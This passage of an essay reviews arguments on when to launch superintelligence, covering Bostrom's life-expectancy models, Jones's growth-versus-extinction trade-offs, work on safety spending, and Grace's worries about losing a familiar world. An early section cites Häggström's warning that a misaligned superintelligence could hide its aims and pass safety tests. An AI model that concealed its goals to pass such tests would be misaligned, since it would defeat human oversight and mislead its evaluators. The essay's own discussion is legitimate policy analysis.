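In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, with an average of 50. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If they ran one test at the beginning, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 80.

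People who can test the system should no longer fix a launch date in advance, but launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. When the system arrives after five years of slow safety research, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another case, where the system is ready now, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent. People are still better off in that case because they spend less time holding back systems that were probably safe.

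Bostrom assumes crude tests that a very dangerous system usually fails, but a real one might pass them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence could understand its situation and hide its aims. He points to growing evidence that present systems are beginning to show such awareness. If dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, passing is no evidence of safety, and launching after several passes would be a mistake.

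### Who should want it sooner

An average hides large differences between people. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone old or ill enough to have a 10 percent chance of dying each year would launch after about four months under the waiting rule. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low chance of dying each year that superintelligence is supposed to bring. If only lifespan matters, she gains nothing from an early launch until her own chance of dying rises with age.

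Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, should therefore want an earlier launch than the average suggests. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth doesn't favour waiting.

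One objection is that the old have already had their share of life. If years beyond 70 add little, superintelligence offers less, while the young could lose the decades they would normally get. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best waiting time significantly longer. He rejects the view because he thinks people undervalue life after 70 only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients valued their remaining time, though the study did not measure how much anyone would value a tenth century.

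People also care about each other. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Leaving out future generations

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting assumption itself. He compared it to advising someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many other people he kills to do it, a goal he called "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that the same reasoning would have led each earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

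The argument from history applies only to gambles with at least about a 3 percent chance of success, because a generation following the now-or-never rule would refuse anything riskier. But it would have accepted a 5 percent chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95 percent chance of extinction. If many successive generations had each taken such a bet, almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

Bostrom replied that governments act on an even narrower basis than his. They care little about people who might live thousands of years from now or about foreigners alive today. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for the present population, and often leave debts to their successors.

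Habryka agreed that governments favour the present, but he thought Bostrom had missed the point, because caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive has a pleasant life. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Another commenter disputed how much people care about extinction, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, asked in the simplest terms, did not rate it as uniquely bad.

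Even a modest concern for later generations changes Bostrom's results a great deal. One commenter programmed the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, that assumption lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent. Discounting and diminishing returns each change the wait in that case by only a couple of years.

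Habryka also complained that the paper states some conclusions outright, such as that surgery is the right comparison, when they hold only if one accepts the assumption. Bostrom pointed to the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", but Habryka didn't think that settled it, because existing people care about the future too. In the PDF, Bostrom writes that weighing both benefits and risks makes it "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, whereas on LessWrong he writes that it becomes "plausible".

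### Killing most people to lengthen other lives

The commenter who programmed the model based another objection on a footnote in which Bostrom explains that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Under the now-or-never rule, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. The commenter asked whether anyone would kill 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that horrifying. But for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the 97 percent chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3 percent could still have descendants.

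Bostrom answered that he had never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple rule shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. It leaves out fairness and diminishing returns, which is why he built the later models. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the same number died. People who care about equal outcomes would also object to a lottery because it leaves some people dead and others with enormous lifespans.

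The commenter replied that, under the more elaborate models, the best choice is still a smaller version of the same bargain. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research lowers it by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 percent. This objection is harder to answer, because a rule that adds up expected years of life does not distinguish killing people from failing to save them, and many people would refuse to kill a third of humanity whatever the survivors gained.

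### Worse outcomes and other cures

In the model, launching a superintelligence either kills everyone or gives everyone a long life. Several commenters thought this left out the worst outcomes, in which a few powerful people align a superintelligence to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Another commenter doubted that these rulers would want servants once machines did everything better, but others answered that some people enjoy dominance for its own sake.

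Suppose the now-or-never rule allowed for such an outcome, in which a failed launch traps people in 1,400-year lives and each year is as bad as a present year is good. Each percentage point of that risk would then count as much as two points of extinction risk. If the years were ten times as bad, a chance of about 9 percent would rule out launching even with no risk of extinction. Bostrom says that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and he takes this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of misalignment, perhaps even 100 percent on the model's assumptions. That would follow only if the survivors' lives were worth living.

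The model may also overstate what people lose by waiting. Medicine could lengthen lives without superintelligence, perhaps with help from weaker AI. If it doubled the time people have left to 80 years, the best wait at a starting risk of 50 percent would grow from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom says that if people became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He also tests a case where mortality drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as the system is ready. With an 80 percent risk and a system ready now, the best pause then grows from about 6 years to 18, or to 34 if people discount the future less.

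A commenter objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely effective anti-ageing treatments are. Bostrom gave no numbers in reply, but agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He added that progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. Weaker AI might speed up progress, which he took as another reason why any pause should come late. A reader who thinks effective treatments are likely within 20 years should therefore want a longer wait than most of his tables give.

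### Whose decision it is

The patient in Bostrom's comparison decides whether to have the operation. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that in the model, a utilitarian planner decides for everyone, and that the model leaves out much of what people want, including a world that doesn't end and that they can understand. Bostrom denied this, writing that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it.

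Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity because he thinks that would amount to a ban. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist". He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the paper. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would take in order to live to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers survey evidence on whether people would accept the bargain.

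Häggström's other complaint is about how others will use the paper. He writes that Bostrom can answer critics who call its conclusions reckless by saying that he was only exploring one moral view, while readers come away thinking that haste is wise. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that counts future generations for later. He has nightmares about the paper reaching policymakers, and worries that it will encourage Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to press on.

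Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this way. Bostrom called the prediction "plausible" and said he wasn't particularly good at staying on message. The paper soon reached readers outside the AI safety field. In February 2026, the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance, but a reader unfamiliar with the term could easily miss that it excludes everyone not yet born.

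## How much risk higher income can justify

In Bostrom's model, AI's main benefit is longer life. Its other major potential benefit is higher income, and the economist Charles Jones has asked how much risk of extinction that would justify. His answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, ranges from almost none to one chance in three, depending mostly on how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer.

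### The stopping rule

Jones imagines a planner who controls an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate of *g* a year and has a yearly chance *d* of killing everyone. Running it for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−dT). In the simplest version, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption, *c*, for good. The planner chooses *T* to maximise

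e^(−dT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, and death counts as zero.

Running the AI for one more year costs people d × u(c), a chance *d* of losing everything that a year of life is worth. In return, consumption rises by *gc*, and each extra dollar adds a little well-being, u′(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the loss and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

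u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/d.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so this value starts at about 6. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they scale the gain and the loss equally, so giving future generations more weight does not change the result in this version.

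If growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent, the ratio of growth to risk (g/d) is 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, and the planner never starts, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

### Forty years or four and a half

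How long the planner takes to raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the returns to extra consumption diminish. Economists measure this with a risk-aversion parameter, which is higher when returns diminish faster. When the parameter is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, meaning consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

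When the parameter is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. This value also starts at 6, but it reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57 percent. The planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 percent. Both results match Jones's table. With a parameter of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 percent.

Jones favours parameter values above 1. He finds it unappealing that, at 1 or below, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York cites studies of how the value people put on their lives rises with income. These studies imply a parameter of about 0.3 to 0.8.

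Anywhere in that range, the value of a year of life would never reach ten years of consumption, so the planner in Jones's example would keep running a 1 percent yearly risk until extinction was practically certain, all for a vanishingly small chance of unlimited wealth. This is a good reason to doubt that estimates based on ordinary differences in pay apply to changes this large.

Suppose an average American who consumes $40,000 a year could instead consume $2.2 million a year for life, at some risk of immediate death. With a parameter of 1, the offer is worth taking if that risk is below 40 percent. The limit falls to about 14 percent with a parameter of 2 and 8 percent with a parameter of 3. Anyone who would refuse the offer even at an 8 percent risk of death should think that higher income justifies very little risk.

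### Why richer people should risk less

A rich person has a more comfortable life to lose, and a 10 percent rise in income improves it less. With a parameter of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. They should want the AI to run for about 11 years, which carries an 11 percent risk of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, so they should never want it to run.

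A well-paid researcher in Berkeley and a content moderator earning a couple of dollars an hour in Nairobi could agree about the odds of extinction and still want opposite policies because their incomes differ. They can't each choose their own level of risk, since extinction would kill them both. The complaint that safety culture undervalues present benefits therefore has some force against safety advocates who judge the trade-off by their own circumstances, but only if the moderator would share in the growth.

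### Infinite income and longer lives

Jones's second model has a single launch with a one-time risk of extinction. Without the launch, consumption still grows by 2 percent a year, and people have an annual mortality rate of 1 percent, which gives them a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
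|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a parameter of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 percent. Well-being can never exceed 7, and an average American is already at 6. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, jumping to the maximum would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to that maximum anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

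The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and 1 percent of people die each year, so future well-being loses 2 percent of its weight annually. Halving mortality reduces this to 1.5 percent and makes the future a third more valuable, which by itself justifies a 25 percent risk. Fast growth raises the justified risk by only about four percentage points. Bostrom's life-expectancy thresholds are high for the same reason. Critics who want AI sooner therefore have a much stronger argument from medicine than from economic growth, at least in rich countries.

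Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction then destroys more value. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that increase comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan would still justify a 50 percent risk to a utilitarian who did not discount the future.

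### When waiting is dangerous too

AI is the only extinction threat that Jones's planner faces. In reality, a pandemic or nuclear war could also end humanity while it waits to develop AI. Binder (2021) weighed that background risk against the risk of launching superintelligence, and Gan (2026) later built on this comparison in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

Binder's only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity gets through the launch, after which an aligned superintelligence protects it from everything else. Let *b* be the background risk each year, *q* the risk from a launch, and *s* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces *q*. Waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by *sq* a year through safety research, but lowers it by *b*(1 − *q*) a year because humanity might not survive the wait. The best time to launch is when *q* has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *s*).

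Under Binder's rule, if the background risk to humanity is 0.1 percent a year and research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent. Bostrom's rule for living people has nearly the same form but gives 18.6 percent. The answers differ so much because Bostrom uses a person's 2.5 percent chance of dying each year instead of the 0.1 percent risk to humanity.

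A government that fears its own destruction may also accept a higher risk. If it puts that danger at 1 percent a year, it should launch at a risk of about 9 percent. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques could backfire. A technique that cut the launch risk from 12 to 6 percent might persuade the government to launch at once, when humanity would be better off waiting. But without the technique, the government would still launch within about three years, at a risk of 9 percent, so the warning matters only if those years would have brought something better, such as a treaty.

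Both rules depend on *s*, the rate at which safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. In his scenario, the regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and promises that AI development will reach each milestone no more than a year late. Without new safety knowledge, the most capable model would be 57 times too dangerous. At the assumed research productivity, making it safe enough would take at least 17 months if all of a lab's computing power went into safety research. At most 30 months are available, so the regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

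Gan proposes doing the safety research first. Computing power doubles every six months in his scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest to continue safety research. If that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two. If research is as productive as assumed, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss deprives them of about 4 percent. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. People who think catastrophe is much less likely than 75 percent would see less benefit in the delay.

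### Whether faster growth is safer

Economic growth might itself reduce existential risk. Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that humanity may be in a time of perils because it is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend what safety requires. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but end the period sooner. Suppose current technology carries a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction and the next stage of technology carries none. The total risk would be almost 10 percent if reaching that stage took 20 years, and about half that if it took ten.

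Richer societies should also be willing to pay more for safety because, as consumption rises, each extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more. Jones's planner eventually stops for the same reason. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth as seemingly consistent with the data. Aschenbrenner allowed that humanity may be unable to avoid catastrophe at any speed if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

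In a later version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their argument is strongest for state risk, the danger of living with technologies that already exist, because stagnation leaves people exposed to it forever. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as an AI whose effects nobody can predict. If each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, faster development brings the danger sooner without changing the total. But if doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, the same progress takes half the time and carries twice the total risk.

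Most of the AI safety field's fears about superintelligence concern transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on that risk. They also show that acceleration can make catastrophe certain when safety policy follows a fixed timetable. In their example, risk rises with the level of technology, while safeguards divide it by the square of the time elapsed. If technology advances with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If it advances with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero, because the safeguards don't reduce risk fast enough.

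The case for growth also doesn't automatically extend to AI. The paper's 2024 version is about a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which all technology speeds up together. Speeding up AI while vaccines, security and safety research lag behind is a different policy. Popular accounts can leave out this distinction. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog essay on the paper, concludes that "time itself becomes dangerous" once any risk exists, though it also quotes the passage on how faster growth can increase transition risk.

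A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, doubted that wealth was the deciding factor, because countries build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered and may do so however rich they are. Getting rich sooner won't end the danger if rivalry is its main cause.

### Spending on safety instead

Jones first studied whether to run a dangerous AI, and later how much to spend on making it safer. The later question avoids some of the conflict over a pause, since safety spending need not delay cures. The spending reduces income, and his first paper suggests that rich people can best afford that loss.

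*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to save a life. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

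Jones's main example has a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the part that can still be removed. Counting only people alive now, Jones calculates that Americans should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent.

That figure looks much too high on his own assumptions. Ten years of such spending would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula seems to include the effects of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost. If it included all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in this example would be zero.

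Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or future people count to some extent. With the cost corrected and everything else unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk, and at a 10 percent risk it is 15.8 percent, Jones's figure. A survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found a median risk estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Even at a 1 percent risk, about 5 percent of GDP is worth spending if the calculation includes one future generation as large as the present population and uses Jones's assumptions about how good its members' lives would be.

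Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The same accounting would inflate these results too. In an interview with Stanford's business school, he said the right amount is at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). A year of that spending costs about $860 per American. It would be worth the money if it lowered everyone's risk of death by one in 12,000, which is one six-hundredth of a 5 percent risk. Nobody knows whether spending that much on safety research would reduce the risk by that amount.

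Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But they argue that democracies can't base policy on longtermism, because it would also demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Private companies are unlikely to fund enough of this work themselves. Jones compares AI labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each thinks the others will race regardless, so it may as well race too. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and using the revenue for safety research.

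### What the planner overlooks

In Jones's model, everyone gets the same growth and faces the same risk. If the gains go to the owners of AI companies instead, a worker whose pay never rises has a *g* of zero and should refuse any risk. Higher taxes on those owners could change that, but the model doesn't include taxes. Nobody in the model can refuse the risk either, so Häggström's demand that most of the world agree before anyone builds superintelligence applies to Jones as much as to Bostrom.

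Jones acknowledges that his model, like Bostrom's, doesn't distinguish a chance of extinction from the certain death of the same share of people. Counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risks. His first paper also leaves out safety research, though he notes that delay might be best while the risk can still be reduced. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post, extends his model and adds the option of a pause. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

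Uncertainty about the risk also matters. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent and never starts if it is 2 percent. If both risk levels are equally likely, the best choice is to run it for about seven and a half years, but this raises expected well-being by less than 1 percent compared with never running it. A planner who disliked unknown odds might reasonably decline to run it at all. Lashkari suggests modelling such a planner, who would prepare for the worst plausible probability, and also one who learns about the danger while adopting the technology.

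Jones also considers catastrophes that kill nobody. AI could leave most people unemployed, concentrate political power, or take away the sense of purpose people get from work. In his models, people would still be better off after all of this as long as they consumed more.

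## The value of a familiar and predictable world

In her short 2023 post "The other side of the tidal wave", Katja Grace of AI Impacts guessed that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. She felt more distressed than that risk alone would explain, because she also found it hard to imagine life staying on course if humanity survived. This kind of loss, which Charles Jones's models leave out, troubled her most.

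Grace expected superhuman AI to end or badly disrupt writing, explaining things to people, friendships in which people can be of use to each other, pride in skills, thinking, learning, working out how to achieve things, and making things. She also expected it to become harder to tell what is conscious. Someone who gets a kind letter today can assume that the writer felt something, and that will be harder to assume once machines write equally kind ones. Nearly everything she named is something people do, so nobody can deliver more of it to them as they could a medicine. Grace didn't trust that the replacements would be good for people, or that anyone could go back if they weren't.

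### Being skilled and being needed

The post drew more than 80 comments on LessWrong. One commenter, a chess player, thought superhuman AI would not devalue any of these things. A grandmaster would beat this player at least nine times in ten, a world champion would easily beat the grandmaster, and the program Stockfish, running on a phone, would beat the champion almost every time. Yet the player enjoys chess more now that programs are so strong, because they can show why a tempting move would have failed. The player thought superintelligence could offer equally good tutoring in every intellectual field. Another commenter added that most people have always known they would never be the best at anything, and that many competitions already forbid outside help.

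The chess example answers the worry about pride and learning well, but it is weaker on the worry about being useful. Nobody outside a friendly game needs either player to win, but someone who explains a tax form to a neighbour wants the neighbour to understand it. If the neighbour's phone explains it better, the neighbour would be doing the helper a favour by asking.

A reader who shared Grace's distress said that being useful, having some political influence and taking part in an economy of similar people were essential to enjoying life. The outcome that AI companies call good seemed to this reader in many ways worse than sudden death. Someone else asked whether these were contests that others had to lose. The reader answered that usefulness isn't a contest, since a labourer in Egypt takes part in the economy too. But as another commenter pointed out, the labourer is useful because the work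 would otherwise go undone, or something else would have to be given up to do it. If an AI could do all important work, that would no longer be true.

People would probably still be useful to each other in some ways. A widow may want to talk to someone who has also lost a husband, no matter how wise an AI is. One commenter expected people to keep needing each other because AI would not share their emotions or their flaws.

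Other readers looked forward to the change. One was "kind of excited and up for the challenge of the new age", as long as nobody died and people kept their power to act. Grace answered that it seemed like a red flag if powerful forces were replacing everything in a person's life while that person focused on not dying. She thought people would be much less relaxed about a smaller change that felt close, such as being forced to move to New York City. Ben Pace replied that he might enjoy exploring New York. He added that a forced move would just be an adventure for someone about to live more than a trillion lifetimes.

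The sharpest reply was wary of the alignment community becoming "temperamentally pessimistic" in a way that colours its judgements, and called Grace's post a fairly central example. Grace kept her estimate of extinction separate from her feelings, giving the estimate first and then saying that her distress went beyond it. The criticism would be serious if gloom had raised that estimate. It fits better with her other prediction, that the replacements for friendship and skill would be poor. She gave no argument for this, and a more cheerful person with the same evidence might expect good replacements.

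### Why predictability is useful

People can want a predictable world because it helps them plan. A medical student gives up years of earnings because she expects hospitals to need doctors for decades. Parents decide what to teach a child by guessing what adults will need to know in 20 years. A middle-aged commenter on Grace's post had spent much of their youth learning software that is now obsolete, and felt less motivated to learn and create as AI improved.

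Slow change also gives people time to notice mistakes. Pagel, a LessWrong commenter who defends the ordinary human suspicion of new things, thinks people should have been more suspicious of leaded petrol. Drivers burned it for decades before governments phased it out. If ten products that harmful arrived every year, researchers would struggle to tell which was making people ill, and several might be hard to give up by the time anyone knew.

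Someone who values predictability only because it is useful should accept a good enough substitute. If the medical student had a guaranteed income and could learn a new profession in a week, she would lose little when hospitals stopped hiring doctors. Another commenter on the post made a similar distinction between people who ignore TikTok and miss some fun, and a peasant during the industrial revolution who bet that everyone would always need food and could lose the fields to a factory and starve. On this view, people mostly need protection from the results of guessing wrong, and a society made rich by AI could afford to provide it. It would be harder to protect them from irreversible mistakes.

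### Keeping what already exists

Other people want to keep the familiar world for its own sake. In his essay "Rescuing Conservatism", the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, argued that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. He had used the same pencil eraser for decades, and although it had worn into a dingy lump, he would have hated to lose it, even if offered an exact copy.

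The eraser mattered to Cohen because of its place in his life. He thought people could also value a thing as the particular thing it is, even if they have no history with it. An art lover who values a painting in this way would not burn it to get a slightly better one. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value would make the exchange.

Cohen did not write about AI, but his argument helps explain why a simulation of the present world would not satisfy Nikola Jurkovic. Even a perfect copy would be a replacement for the world he knew, however pleasant life in it might be. Likewise, someone who values an old friend gains less than an outsider might think from a machine that is better company, because they aren't looking for a wittier friend.

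Cohen himself stated some of this argument's limits. He accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a loss. He also defended only things that have value, so his argument does not protect long-standing injustices, malaria or dementia. A conservative of his kind could welcome any cure that left friendships, skills and towns as they were. Superintelligence might not make that possible, because the system that finds the cure could also do everyone's job.

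People born after the change would have the same sort of reason to keep their own world, including its friendships and towns. Cohen's argument therefore gives people alive today a reason to resist losing what they have, but it doesn't imply that their grandchildren would be worse off.

### The reversal test

One commenter replied to Grace by accusing her of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present just because it is the present. The commenter suggested replacing "AI" in her post with "industrial revolution", and noted that most people would rather live now than in the Middle Ages. The comparison shows that large changes can turn out well, but not that Grace is biased, since she could prefer the present to both the Middle Ages and the world after AI.

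Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a more careful check in 2006, the reversal test, for claims that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad. Nesov (2010) explains in *Status Quo Bias* that a person who makes such a claim should ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. If that would be bad too, there should be strong reasons to think that the present level is the best, at least among nearby levels. Without such reasons, the objection probably reflects status quo bias.

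Suppose that people now have to learn a new trade every 20 years, and that AI will make it every two years. A worker who thinks this would be bad should imagine the opposite change, in which a trade lasts 200 years. If she would prefer that, she isn't favouring the present. If she would dislike it as well, perhaps because medicine would hardly improve, she needs to explain why 20 years is about right. She could say that people need years to master a trade and more years to pass it on, but that keeping the same trades for two centuries would leave too many problems unsolved. That answer is sensible, but it supports a range of perhaps 10 to 50 years, so it gives her no reason to object if AI shortens the period from 20 years to 15.

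On Cohen's reasoning, a villager might object to both doubling and halving the size of her village because either change would destroy the place she loves. She doesn't need to believe that the village has the best possible number of houses. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer filthy hedonist argues that keeping the present state isn't biased when the drawbacks of changing it are large enough to offset the advantages. Cohen would count the loss of valued things among those drawbacks.

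Almost anyone could defend the present in this way, so Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to separate the drawbacks of making a change from the merits of its result. Suppose a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors counteract it with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison disappears. If nobody intervenes, people will become cleverer than ever before. Someone who had opposed making people cleverer should now want to put something back in the water to prevent this. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that the objection was not really to higher intelligence.

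The double reversal test helps separate two objections that Grace's post suggests. One is to the upheaval. If that were her only objection, she should accept the same world after AI as long as people got there gently over several generations. The other is to a world in which nobody needs her explanations, and a slow transition would only postpone that loss.

Another way to look for bias is to imagine that the new situation had always been normal. *Seeing Status Quo Bias* applies this test to meetings with lawyers. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, most clients met their lawyers in person. If remote meetings had been the custom, few would have asked to come in. The pandemic then made remote meetings the custom, and the essay predicts that only a few clients will insist on returning to in-person meetings.

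Suppose that people had always had superhuman AI to write, teach and advise, and that someone offered to take it away. They could then be useful to each other, but many more of them would die of cancer. Most would probably refuse, which is some evidence that Grace overvalues the present. But life with AI would have shaped the people refusing. A commenter on her post described a future whose inhabitants are happy by their own standards, after a process that people today would have rejected if they had understood it. The inhabitants' happiness won't reassure anyone who fears being changed in that way.

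### A world people can understand

One of Jan Kulveit's complaints about Bostrom's timing model was that it ignores people's wish for a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people may want this, but thought AI might help provide it by giving better explanations and perhaps by making people more intelligent. He also doubted that anyone understands the present world very well. Most people use devices and deal with institutions they don't understand, and even physicists lack a theory of quantum gravity.

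Bostrom's reply is convincing about how things work, but people can live comfortably without knowing that. Someone who has no idea how a phone works still knows what it will do when she presses a button, roughly what it costs, and whom to complain to when it breaks. She understands her world well enough to act in it. A superb explanation of the economy would help her little if the economy changed again before she could use it. Greater intelligence might let her keep up, but it would also change her, which some people would see as another loss.

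Bostrom's timing model can account for this kind of loss, because it includes how good each year is after the launch. Suppose that living in a bewildering world makes every year half as good. The highest risk worth taking under his now-or-never rule falls only from 97 to 94 percent, because people would still live 1,400 more years instead of 40, or 35 times as long. They should turn down a safe launch only if it made life less than one thirty-fifth as good. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, they should turn it down if it made life more than a third worse. Someone who thinks that familiarity should weigh heavily therefore has to doubt the enormous lifespans or, like Cohen, refuse to treat everything valuable as part of one total.

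### Living apart from the change

People who want a familiar life might be able to keep one while everyone else's life changes. A friend of one of Grace's commenters suggested letting AI do its work elsewhere while people lived much as they do now, except that death would be a choice. A more extreme proposal would give everyone a personal environment built to their own taste. Grace replied that this would work only for people whose preferences don't involve other people or the world.

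Most of what she listed does involve other people. If she wants to explain things to friends who need the explanation, her friends have to go without AI too, and they may not want to. Another commenter described how a group's agreement to live normally, without pain but also without enhancement, could break down. Each member would be tempted to ask the AI in secret for 20 extra IQ points, so as to enjoy both the old way of life and an advantage over the neighbours. The same commenter thought humanity might divide into communities that changed at different speeds, with AI guarding the borders so that the faster ones couldn't disturb the slower ones.

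A harsher reply was that a country that bans AI is like one that gives up firearms, and that armed countries had conquered every country that did so. The comparison is a little too strong, since small states with weak armies survive today under the protection of stronger ones. But a community without AI would also survive only as long as whoever controlled the AI outside it allowed.

### Fear of the future

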